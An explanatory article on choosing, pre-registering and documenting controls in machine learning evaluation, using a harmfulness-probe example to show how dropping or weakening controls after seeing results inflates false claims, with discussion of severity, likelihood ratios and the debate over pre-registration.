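# Pre-registering and documenting the choice of controls in machine learning evaluation

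## What a control is, and when it can be chosen

A control is a comparison condition that researchers run to rule out a rival explanation of a result. In a drug trial, the group that takes a placebo is a control. In machine learning, a control may be an older method scored on the same test, a network with random weights, or a dataset with shuffled labels. Researchers sometimes choose controls before they have any results and sometimes long after, and a finished paper may not show which. Pre-registration shows when they chose by having them put their hypotheses, controls and analyses into a dated record before they see the results it covers. Leading medical journals have required a form of pre-registration for clinical trials since 2005. Psychologists adopted it during their field's replication crisis, and machine learning researchers did so later.

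Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents the harmfulness of a request. They feed it 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and record its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, on these activations. The probe is right 90% of the time on prompts held back from training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Whether this is evidence that the model has learned something about harm depends on three scores the researchers do not have yet: the probe's score on random labels, its score on a random network, and the score of a classifier that sees only the words.

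### What each control rules out

Random labels take the least work of any control. The researchers shuffle the labels, so that prompts are marked "harmful" at random, then retrain the probe and test it on held-back prompts. It should now do no better than guessing. A score of 70% would point to a fault in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers by its score on the test prompts, or to a test set too small to rule out chance. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes to distinguish three states of the evidence given to a language model, and it reports the usual outcome. Across thirteen models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 on real labels and about 0.33, which is chance, on shuffled ones. Random labels can also measure how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used them this way, giving every word one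 fixed random label wherever it occurred.

A randomised-network control runs the same probe on the same prompts, using a network with the same architecture but random weights. It is harder to beat than it sounds, because random layers preserve enough of the input for a classifier to recover a good deal about which words went in. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotion in a dead fish, reports this comparison for BERT, an early language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those on 100 copies with fresh random weights.

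A results table could use the label "random baseline" for several different controls, though. In another experiment in the same paper, on the geography of place names, the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each word at the model's input) and randomised only the layers after them, which isolates what those later layers add. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) instead replaced the activations with random vectors of the same size and variance. These vectors contain no information about the input, so they are easy to beat.

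Harmful prompts mention bombs and poison more often than harmless ones do, so a probe can separate the two by detecting keywords. The control for this is a classifier given only the text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran it on XSTest, a set of prompts with the same alarming words in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe ones). The probes beat the control by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On a second set, drawn from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. For some concepts, a classifier that uses only word counts does much worse than one that reads activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for activations on sentiment, since word counts miss that "not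 bad" is praise.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a real study close to the invented case, in which a probe on a model with 70 billion parameters predicted which prompts would derail the model. The probe's balanced accuracy, which weights the classes equally, peaked at 0.866 and beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. The researchers then trained the same probe on a small Llama model that had never produced the derailed responses, and it reached 0.72. Much of the first probe's accuracy therefore came from ambiguity in the prompts that any competent reader could detect. The large model's probe scored about 14 points higher, and the researchers allowed that some of this gap might come from the large model encoding the same prompts in finer detail.

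Shuffled labels and random weights are negative controls, conditions in which the claimed effect should be absent. If the effect appears there too, the claim is in doubt. For a claim that pushing activations along some direction changes a model's behaviour, a push of equal length in a random direction is a negative control. The word classifier is a baseline, a control that is another method or model. In a positive control, the researchers know that the effect is present and check that their test finds it. For example, they might train the probe to recognise the language of each prompt. If it failed at that, a low score on harmfulness would be uninformative. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, applied the same logic to a simulator of fluid flow. With a sign flipped in its equations, the simulator still passed the conservation, energy-budget and analytic-solution tests, so Modgil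 added three more tests that caught the error.

### The statistical terms

Researchers usually judge the gap between a result and its control by a p-value: the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if only the rival explanation, or null hypothesis, were true. Where they can repeat the control, they can get it by counting. If they run the control B times, and k of those runs score as high as the real probe or higher, then

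p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 200 shuffled runs and none as high, p is 1/201, or about 0.005. Twenty runs can never give less than 1/21, about 0.048.

By convention, many researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The false-positive rate, the share of tests that report an effect where none exists, then stays at or below 5%, provided nobody picked the test for its outcome. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that does exist. Power matters most when a comparison fails to reach significance. BERT's sentiment probes did not significantly beat the random copies, but their lead grew in the later layers, where a test with more power might have confirmed it.

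A test is confirmatory if the researchers fixed its rule before seeing the data, and exploratory if they were still looking for something worth testing. Modgil tags each result as one or the other, and also tags an analysis as post hoc if the researchers chose it after seeing the results it concerns, even if the data had stayed sealed until the confirmatory test. Similarly, a post hoc control is one that researchers chose after they knew some of the study's results.

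### The histories a control can have

Suppose that two papers on harmfulness probes print the same table.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activations of the trained model | 90% |
| The same activations, labels shuffled | 51% |
| Activations of a random network | 68% |
| Words of the prompt | 74% |

Paper A specified all three controls, with their settings, before training any probes, and then ran them. Paper B chose its controls after getting its 90% result. Its random network scored 79% with the first seed (the number that fixes the random draw) and 68% with the fourth, and the paper reported the fourth. Its first text classifier, which counted sequences of characters, scored 88%, so paper B replaced it with one that counts whole words. Every figure in paper B is a correct measurement, and the released code reproduces the table exactly, so a reader with only the tables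 cannot tell which paper chose its controls in advance.

Paper A has the simplest history, because its control was fixed before any result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model keeps through pretraining, claims that all its confirmatory metrics, thresholds and predictions were fixed this early. A plan can also qualify if it is revised before any results are seen. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) reports a single revision, which the researchers made to correct a specification error before they had observed any experimental data. They then froze the plan again.

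Researchers may instead add a control after seeing the main result but before running the control. By then they know which claim it threatens, but not how it will come out. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), on failures that follow the merging of models, documents this sequence version by version. The early versions of its plan predate any result. A later version added a check on whether one measured signal was an artefact of a low-precision number format, and the researchers froze the rules for reading the check before it ran. They gave a 55% probability that the signal was real, but it was not. In *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), the control had its own protocol, frozen on 7 July 2026, one day before the control model's evaluations. The date shows that the control's result did not shape its design, but not how much the researchers already knew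 about the main result. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) states explicitly that the researchers wrote the frozen plan for its third study knowing the first two studies' results and were not blind to the direction of the pattern.

Researchers can also run a control first and decide whether to report it after seeing the result. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports one whose result was awkward. The researchers injected a signal into a model's activations at several strengths and trained a probe to locate it. At strength zero there was no signal to locate, yet in one setting the probe scored 14.1%. A check labelled post hoc suggested that this was unlikely to be luck (p = 0.018). The researchers could not find the cause but reported the score anyway. In the same setting, the probe scored between 13.5% and 14.8% on the injected runs. Without the strength-zero result,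 a reader would have compared 14.8% with nominal chance and seen a faint signal, but it is only slightly higher than the 14.1% scored with no injection.

Some planned comparisons are never completed. The plan for *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) included fifteen runs, three conditions on each of five subjects, but one run failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to recording it as missing if it failed again, and it did. This removed the largest subject from the paired comparisons. Readers know about the missing run because the plan was on file. Without it, the researchers could have presented a study of four subjects, and readers would have had no reason to ask about a fifth.

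A control can also keep its name in the table while its settings change, as Paper B's random network does. Even a shuffled-label control has several settings. *Refit the Probe* (2026) specifies a control probe with the same capacity and training budget as the real one, ten shuffles, and three model seeds. For baselines, the tuning budget matters more. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, list 41 design decisions that can lead to false conclusions, including weak baselines, unequal computing budgets, and careful tuning of only the favoured method. Choosing a baseline by its results can also make a paper's claim harder to sustain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tried several word-count classifiers and reported the strongest, which its probe still beat, and Tsatsos used the best of four text classifiers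 as the baseline in the figures.

### Pre-registration, registered reports and internal locks

A dated record would distinguish paper A from paper B. In an ordinary pre-registration, the researchers deposit their plan, usually with a public registry, and proceed without needing approval. In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the results exist, and if they approve it, the journal provisionally accepts the paper whatever the outcome. Reviewers can therefore ask for a missing control while the researchers can still specify it in advance. Gundersen and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI research had lacked registered reports until the journal *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* introduced them.

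An internal lock is a plan that authors freeze in their own files, with no outside registry. Most of the 2026 studies with frozen plans described above work this way; Modgil calls the arrangement a lighter protocol without prior review. *Natural Ungrokking* froze its plan at a named tag in version control, appended every later change as a dated amendment, and released the plan and the tag. *What Does a Harness Repair?* recorded the time of its freeze, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, and a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Its repository is not public, so outsiders have to take the date on trust for now.

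### An early date does not make a good control

A control registered in advance can still be nearly worthless. If the researchers in the invented case had registered shuffled labels as their only control, their probe would have passed, but so would a keyword detector. Although the text classifier that a reviewer requests after reading about the 90% is post hoc, it tests the rival explanation most likely to be true. *Excess Separability* (2026), which concerns probes for test questions that leaked into a model's training data, requires both a random-label task and the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

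Experts also disagree about whether particular controls work as intended. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label can create a rather trivial task, one that a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that accuracy on such a task drops when the probe reads a random network, so the score does not measure the probe alone.

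The phrase "random-label control" can refer to different tests. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict from a model's internal state whether it will recover the right answer. The success rate depends on where in the reasoning that state sits, so a probe could score well by decoding only the position. One of the study's controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and so measures what the probe decodes beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the real probe can beat the control only by separating successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of the main analysis beat this control, with an average lead of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. A plan that specified only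 "a random-label control" would have let the researchers choose between the two tests after seeing the scores.

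## How choosing controls after the results changes error rates

In the invented example, paper B chose its controls after its probe had scored 90%. How much a late choice raises the chance of a false claim depends on the rule for getting from the test results to the claim. For common rules, the increase can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic. Each test below has a false-positive rate of 5%. A method "beats" a control if its lead in the data is significant, and "truly beats" it if the lead would persist with unlimited data.

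### Claims that require beating every control

Researchers make a conjunction claim only if their result beats every control on a fixed list. The claim doesn't need the stricter thresholds usually advised for multiple tests, so researchers with three controls can run each of the three tests at the 5% significance level. The Bonferroni correction, for example, would divide that 5% by three.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved that a buyer who accepts a product only if it passes every test does not need to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. His example is upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each standard at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. The risk of accepting a fabric that falls short on some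 standard is still at most 5%.

The proof carries over to controls directly. Suppose the conjunction claim is false. Then there is at least one control, call it S, that the method does not truly beat. The researchers will make the claim only if the method passes every test, including the test against S. It passes that one by luck at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the others as well cannot make a false claim more likely. If R_i is the event that the method beats control i, and a is the false-positive rate of each test, then

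P(R_1 and R_2 and ... and R_k) ≤ P(R_S) ≤ a.

This procedure does not assume that the tests are independent, which matters because comparisons that share a method and a test set are dependent. Statisticians call it an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union ("the method fails to beat control 1, or control 2, or control 3") and the claim is an intersection ("the method beats all three").

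The rate of false claims can reach 5%, but only in the worst case, which Berger showed is a product that just fails one standard and is very good on all the others. For a machine learning method, this means tying with one control and beating the rest by so much that it is almost certain to pass those tests. If the method instead ties with all three controls and the tests are independent, the chance of a false claim is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

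Under the rule, adding a control also has a very different effect from dropping one. Suppose a reviewer asks for a fourth control after reading the results, and the researchers agree to withdraw the claim if the method does not beat it. The chance of passing four tests cannot exceed the chance of passing the first three, so the added control cannot raise the false-positive rate of the original claim. At worst it is useless, as when the researchers pick a version that they already know their method beats. If researchers drop a control, the proof still holds, but only for a claim about the remaining controls, and researchers seldom narrow their claim to match.

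### Reporting any control that the method beats

Now suppose that researchers run several controls and write a paper if their method beats any of them, reporting only that comparison. If the method truly beats none of the k controls and the tests are independent, it fails all of them with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^k.

When there is no real effect and each test is independent with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% for three controls and 40% for ten. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, on drug trials that compare several treatments at once, gives 19% for four tests. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated a researcher who measures ten uncorrelated outcomes and reports one that reaches significance, and also got roughly 40%. Larger samples did not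 lower this rate, since each test has a 5% false-positive rate at any sample size.

Real comparisons are rarely independent, because the same method appears in all of them. If its runs happen to come out well, its lead over every control grows. Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, worked out the effect for several treatments that share one control, and the algebra is the same for several controls that share one method. If each average score has variance v, the difference between the method and each control has variance 2v. Any two of these differences have covariance v, because both include the method's score, so their correlation is v/2v, or 1/2.

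With that correlation, one-sided tests and normally distributed scores, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 14% to about 12% for three controls, and from 40% to about 25% for ten. The correlation depends on the number of runs: by Dunnett's formula, it is 0.8 when the method has 5 runs and each control has 20, and 0.2 when the method has 20 runs and each control has 5. When the comparisons share little data, the chance of a false positive falls only slightly. *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial* describes a trial in which two comparisons share 134 of their 234 control patients, and reports a 0.0477 chance of any false positive, against 0.0494 for two separate trials.

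The same correlation has a drawback. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* points out that in a drug trial with a shared control group, one false positive makes others more likely, because every comparison uses the same control patients, who may have happened to do badly. When a machine learning method is compared with several baselines, the comparisons share the method's own few runs. A lucky set of seeds can therefore make it beat five baselines at once, and those five wins should not be counted as independent confirmations.

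Dunnett corrected for multiple comparisons by requiring a larger difference between treatment and control. In an example with three treatments, one control and three measurements of each, a single one-sided test would require a lead of about 1.86 standard errors, and his tables require 2.42. However, Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that trials of distinct treatments with a shared control should not have to adjust. A researcher can treat each comparison as a separate investigation with its own error rate, as the organisers of STAMPEDE did in a trial that added treatments over time. The same argument applies to a paper that reports all ten of its comparisons and makes a separate claim about each, but not to a paper that bases one general claim on whichever comparison came out well.

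The best-known estimate of how dropping a condition changes the false-positive rate comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated an experiment with three conditions (low, medium and high), drawing 20 observations for each from the same normal distribution, so there was no real effect. Each dataset was tested four times, once for each pair of conditions and once for a linear trend across all three. In 12.6% of 15,000 datasets, at least one test was significant at the 5% level. This is lower than the 18.5% expected from four independent tests because these four reuse the same 60 observations. At the 1% level, the rate was 2.8%, still nearly three times the threshold. When the simulated researcher could also choose between two outcome measures, add observations after a first look, and control for gender or not, the rate at the 5% level reached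 60.7%.

They also ran a real experiment in which undergraduates listened to one of three songs. They first reported only two of the songs and adjusted the participants' ages for their fathers' ages. By this analysis, hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The paper prints the full account alongside this one, with the dropped song, 34 participants rather than 20, and a p-value of 0.33 without the adjustment. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that they and many colleagues had freely admitted to dropping conditions to reach significance. They write that everyone knew this was wrong but thought it was about as serious as jaywalking, until the simulations persuaded them that it was closer to bank robbery.

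Simmons and colleagues considered but rejected correcting the significance threshold for this kind of flexibility, because a correction needs a count of the analyses that could have produced the result, and nobody can supply one, especially not the reader. Instead, they asked authors to report every experimental condition, including the ones that failed. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, applied the argument to machine learning, where a researcher may try many ideas against a benchmark and publish the most promising. They recommended stating in advance which settings a search will cover, or at least how it will select among them.

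Replication protects against this kind of luck if it repeats the same comparison. Suppose a first study finds an effect by choosing which two of three conditions to compare, and a second must use the same pair and find the effect in the same direction. If there is no real effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level gives the second study a 2.5% chance of success, however freely the first one chose. *Accumulating evidence across studies* explores this constraint in simulations that start from those of Simmons and colleagues and require consistent methods across a series of studies. The protection against luck disappears if each study can choose its own pair. Replication also does not help against the selection in the next example, which does not depend on luck.

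### Dropping the strong control

So far, the method has been no better than any control, and selection has multiplied its chances of a lucky result. More commonly, the method beats a weak control and ties with a strong one. For the probe for harmful prompts, the weak control is shuffled labels, which the probe truly beats, and the test has 90% power to show it. The strong control is a classifier that sees only the words. If the probe does no better than this classifier because it too only picks up on words like "bomb", then the claim that the network represents harmfulness, over and above the words, is unsupported, and any paper that makes it makes a false claim.

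If the researchers have committed to beating both controls, they make the false claim only when the probe passes the first test, with probability 0.90, and also passes the second by luck, with probability 0.05. For independent tests,

0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045,

or 4.5%. If the tests share the probe's runs, the figure is a little higher, but Berger's result caps it at 5%.

If the researchers drop the strong control whenever the probe fails to beat it, they can reach the false claim in two ways. In 4.5% of cases, the probe beats both controls and they report both. In another 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95), the probe beats only the shuffled labels and they report only that control. The false claim therefore appears in 90% of cases, twenty times as often as when they always report both controls.

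Multiple testing explains very little of this increase. If the probe truly beat neither control, reporting whichever comparison came out significant would give a false-positive rate of 9.75%, and a Bonferroni correction would bring that back below 5%. Here the correction barely helps, because the probe really does beat the weak control, shuffled labels. The paper reports this result correctly but uses it to support a conclusion that requires beating the strong control.

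| Rule for making the claim | False claims, 90% power against the weak control | False claims, 99% power against the weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only if the method beats both controls | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| Drop the strong control unless the method beats it | 90% | 99% |
| Drop it in the same way, but run each test at 2.5% | 83% | 98% |

The right-hand column shows what a larger test set would give. The extra data, which usually protects researchers from error, here makes them almost certain to make the false claim, because the probe's lead over the weak control becomes easier to detect. Replication is also unlikely to expose the error, since another laboratory that repeats the shuffled-label comparison will get the same result nine times out of ten.

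Even if researchers drop a failed strong control only one time in ten, the rate of false claims rises to 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.855, or 13%, nearly three times the rate under the fixed list. Weakening a control instead of dropping it has the same effect. Paper B replaced its text classifier with a weaker one, so its table still has a row for the words of the prompt, but the row no longer contains the strong control.

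Choosing controls after the results also reduces how much a reader can learn from the paper. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) measure the evidence in a convincing result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a probe that represents harmfulness would beat each control with 90% power. Under the fixed list, a true claim passes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and a false one 4.5% of the time, for a ratio of 18. A reader who began at even odds should end up about 95% confident. If the researchers drop the strong control whenever the probe fails to beat it, true and false claims both pass 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, and the reader should still be at even odds.

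A reader who knew that controls were chosen after the results could judge a claim more accurately by checking which controls the paper reports. Papers would report only the weak control for 9% of true claims and 85.5% of false ones, so the absence of the strong control would divide the odds that a claim is true by 9.5. Few readers can make this calculation, because they do not know that anyone ran the strong control. There is a separate dispute about whether the date of a choice should matter to a reader who knows about every control.

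### Selection among random draws

Random networks, shuffled labels and random directions give a different score with each draw, so researchers have to decide how many draws to take and which to report.

Suppose a researcher claims that pushing activations along a certain direction makes a model more polite, and compares that direction with m random ones. If the chosen direction is no different from a random one, all m + 1 directions are equally likely to have the largest effect, so the probability that the chosen one does is 1/(m + 1). This is the smallest p-value the comparison can give, and it is the value the counting formula for p-values gives when no control run scores as high as the real one.

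With one random direction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. A useless direction would beat the random one half the time, so a paper that reports a single random direction as its control has shown very little, however large the gap. The researcher needs 19 random directions to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. A researcher can report a smaller p-value from fewer random directions by assuming that their effects follow a normal distribution and counting how many standard deviations away the real effect lies. But ten random directions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation and almost no information about how often extreme values occur, so the small p-value depends mainly on the assumption of normality.

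Choosing which random draw to report does more harm than taking too few draws. A useless direction has a 9% chance (1/11) of beating the strongest of ten random directions, but a 91% chance (10/11) of beating the weakest. If the scores are normally distributed, the weakest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so reporting it as "the random control" inflates the apparent effect by that much on average. Paper B did this on a smaller scale when it reported the fourth seed of its random network and left out the first, which scored higher. If the fourth was the weakest of four, a network with no learned knowledge would have had an 80% chance of beating it.

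The researcher can also try many versions of the real method and report the best one. For example, a probe might have a separate score at each of 32 layers. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − g)^m, where g is the chance that one attempt looks convincing when there is no real effect and m is the effective number of independent attempts. The chance of at least one convincing result reaches one half after about 0.69/g attempts, or about fourteen if g is 5%. They also give the expected size of the best score among many null results. For 1,000 attempts, it is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, which a single attempt would reach about one time in a thousand.

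A random control can measure this inflation if it goes through the same selection. When researchers report the real probe at its best layer, they should also train each shuffled-label probe at all 32 layers and report its best layer. Kamitani and Shirakawa call a control that skips this step "shallow". Such a control measures how often one attempt looks convincing by chance, but the paper reports the best of many attempts. The control should also repeat any selection of prompts, learning rate and scoring rule. Researchers who repeat the whole procedure don't need to count their attempts, which answers part of the objection Simmons and colleagues raised to corrections, but they do need to write down their selection rule precisely enough to run it again on random labels.

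### How a critic can select too

The fixed list protects the reader against a false claim, but the person proposing the method risks having a good method rejected. In quality control, the risk of accepting a bad product is called the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk. Berger's rule holds the consumer's risk at 5%, while the producer's risk depends on the length of the list.

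Suppose a sound method truly beats all of its controls, and each test has 90% power to detect this. With three independent controls, all the comparisons are significant 73% of the time (0.9^3 = 0.73), but with ten this happens only 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, at least one comparison misses significance by chance. A critic who runs ten controls can then cast doubt on a sound method by publishing only a failed comparison, and every number in the critique could be correct, as every number in paper B is.

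Correlation reduces this problem a little. If the controls share the method's runs and the comparisons have a correlation of 1/2, as in Dunnett's equal-sized groups, the sound method passes all ten about 60% of the time. More data also helps, but to pass ten independent tests 90% of the time, the method needs about 99% power in each, which takes roughly 1.8 times as much data as 90% power. Producing the extra data may take a few hours of computing for a random network or a word classifier, but for a baseline that someone has to retrain from scratch, it can take as much computing as the study itself.

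*More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) notes that tests which require every comparison to succeed often have poor power. Among tests in which a stronger lead can never turn a success into a failure, this simple rule is already the most powerful, so more powerful tests have to give up that property. One of them, for two independent comparisons, makes the claim whenever both p-values fall in the same band of width 0.05, from 0–0.05 up to 0.45–0.50. A method with p-values of 0.47 and 0.48 would pass, while one with 0.01 and 0.20 would fail. The false-positive rate is still at most 5%, because when a method ties with one control, its p-value against that control has only a 5% chance of landing in the same band as the other. Few reviewers would accept a paper on that basis, and the test assumes independence, which does not hold for comparisons that share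 a method.

The list of controls should be short, with each control ruling out a different rival explanation and every test having high power. Ten near-copies of the same baseline increase the producer's risk and rule out little that the first did not. Critics should choose their controls as carefully as proponents do. When a critic reports a failed control, readers should know how many others the critic tried and whether the test could have detected a lead as large as the one in the original paper. A nonsignificant result from a test with 30% power is weak evidence that the method and the control are equal.

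### Repeated use of one test set

All of these calculations assume the researchers planned the tests without seeing any scores. In practice, machine learning researchers score a method on a test set, change something, and score it again on the same set. Each score influences the next choice, and the resulting errors can be much larger than the formula for several separate tests predicts.

A simple version is deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations in each of two conditions, tests for a difference, then adds one observation to each condition and retests until the result is significant or each condition has 50. When there is no real effect, this researcher still finds a significant difference 22% of the time. Adding random seeds until a method beats its baseline is the same procedure.

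The problem is worse when a researcher combines information from earlier scores. If a test set has 1,000 prompts labeled by coin flips, no classifier can be expected to score above 50%. When a researcher scores 100 classifiers that guess at random, their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, and the best one scores about 54%. Picking that classifier is ordinary selection, and a correction for 100 tests would account for it.

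The researcher now reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, then has all 100 vote on each prompt. Each classifier now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, by about 1.3 points on average, and voting combines these small advantages into a score of about 60% on the test set. That is more than six standard deviations above chance, so it would easily remain significant after a correction for 101 tests. On fresh prompts, the combined classifier would score 50%. The researcher saw only the 100 accuracy figures and none of the labels, but together those figures contained enough information about the labels to produce a false result.

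The same process can distort a comparison with a control when researchers apply it to only one side. Suppose they try 20 equally good variants of their method on a test set of 1,000 prompts and run the baseline once. If true accuracy is 90% and the variants' errors are independent, the best variant gains almost two percentage points by luck. The actual gain is usually smaller because variants of one method tend to make the same mistakes. Still, fixing the baseline in advance does not make the comparison fair if researchers pick the best of 20 variants on the test set.

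Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Researchers do not see the held-out data. They send each question, such as how accurate a new classifier is, to a program that computes the answer on both the training and held-out data. If the two answers differ by no more than a threshold, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.

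Suppose the researcher tries the voting trick with this program, the training set also has 1,000 prompts with random labels, and the threshold is six points. For nearly all of the guessing classifiers, the training and held-out scores differ by less than six points, so the program returns the training score and the researcher reverses answers to suit the training set. The combined classifier then scores 60% on the training set and 50% on the held-out prompts. This gap exceeds the threshold, so the program returns a figure near 50%, and the researcher learns that the result was false.

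As Kamitani and Shirakawa summarise the result, researchers can query such a held-out set many times without losing its guarantees. But the budget covers only a limited number of disagreements, after which the researchers need new data. The answers are also only about as accurate as the threshold allows. A program with a six-point threshold cannot confirm a three-point lead over a baseline, and a lower threshold requires a larger held-out set. Everyone must also query the held-out set through the program, which is impossible to enforce for a public benchmark whose test labels anyone can download.

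It is not clear how often reuse does this much damage in practice. The voting trick is a worst case, designed to extract as much as possible from each score, and researchers trying to improve a method do not normally do that. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a study that built a fresh test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped a good deal on the new images, but the study attributed most of the drop to differences between the two image sets, not to overfitting from reuse.

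A protected test set also doesn't stop researchers from choosing controls after seeing the results. In the example with the strong and weak controls, the reusable holdout would accurately measure the probe's lead over shuffled labels, but the researchers could still leave the word classifier out of the paper.

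## Whether the time of choice should affect belief

Suppose a paper reports that a harmfulness probe beats a word classifier, and a reader learns that the researchers chose the classifier after the probe had scored 90%. The probe's lead is unchanged, but methodologists disagree about whether the reader should now believe the paper's claim less. Some hold that a passed test is good evidence only if a false claim would probably have failed it, and that readers need the test's history to judge this. Others hold that readers can judge a test from its design, its data and the reasons for it, regardless of when someone thought of it.

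### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the hypothesis would very probably have failed it, or passed less well, had it been false. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, calculates how selective reporting lowers severity. One test with a false-positive rate of 5% can support a conclusion with a severity of at least 0.95. If a researcher runs three such tests and reports only the one that was significant, the minimum severity drops to 0.86. A reader who doesn't know about the other two tests cannot work out the severity of the published one. Similarly, a reader who sees that a probe beat two controls needs to know whether there was a third that the researchers could have dropped.

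In *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, Lakens (2019) draws on Mayo's account to argue that the purpose of pre-registration is to let other people evaluate how capable a test was of falsifying the prediction. In lecture slides, Lakens (2025) grants that registration by itself makes a study neither better nor worse if the researchers are perfectly honest. But even honest researchers can overlook their own choices, and *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* credits registration with reducing this unnoticed flexibility.

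### Selection and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio expresses the same idea, because undisclosed selection raises its denominator, the probability that a false claim passes. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's main example, one analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2% of the time if it is false. The ratio is 45, or 5.5 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. If researchers run 20 independent analyses and report the best, a false claim produces at least one convincing result 33% of the time (1 − 0.98^20), and the ratio falls to 2.7, or 1.4 bits. A reader who began at even odds should be about 98% confident in the claim in the first case and 73% in the second. The example keeps the numerator at 90%. A true claim would also benefit from 20 attempts, but allowing for that raises the ratio only to about 3.

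Some statisticians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable those data are under each hypothesis. The date of a hypothesis then seems irrelevant. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that the principle applies only after someone has correctly described what happened. A reader who sees the best of 20 analyses has learned that at least one of the 20 was convincing. If the claim is false, this is much more likely than one particular analysis being convincing, so the reader can accept the principle and still discount the result.

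### The case against registration

*Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) reviews 17 arguments for registration and rejects the idea that readers need it to judge credibility. Rubin distinguishes between historical transparency, which shows how a study differs from its plan, and contemporary transparency, which shows how it compares with other studies the researchers could have done, planned or not. Researchers provide contemporary transparency by explaining their choices, releasing their data and code, and showing whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. He argues that once they have done this, the plan adds nothing. If they registered test A but used test B, readers should ask whether B is a good test, which they can judge without knowing about A.

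Rubin doesn't defend all selective reporting. A woman who takes a pregnancy test and a drug test and mentions only the first hasn't misled anyone about being pregnant, but she has if she takes 100 pregnancy tests and mentions only the one positive result. In another of his examples, a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. In his view, a claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne needs a correction for 20 tests, but a claim about green ones doesn't, even if the researcher conceals the other 19 tests.

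The likelihood ratio partly supports Rubin. If the researcher would have reported every significant colour, and each test has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio for green is 18 whatever the result for red. However, the reader does not know that green was one of 20 equally plausible candidates and so had only a twentieth of the total prior probability. Rubin answers that readers can judge prior plausibility from the published argument. For example, if earlier work shows that vitamin C improves mood and that apples contain a lot of it, readers can evaluate the hypothesis that apples improve mood, even if the researcher thought of it only after seeing the result. He concedes that flexible theorists can explain almost anything, but expects readers to recognise a poor explanation.

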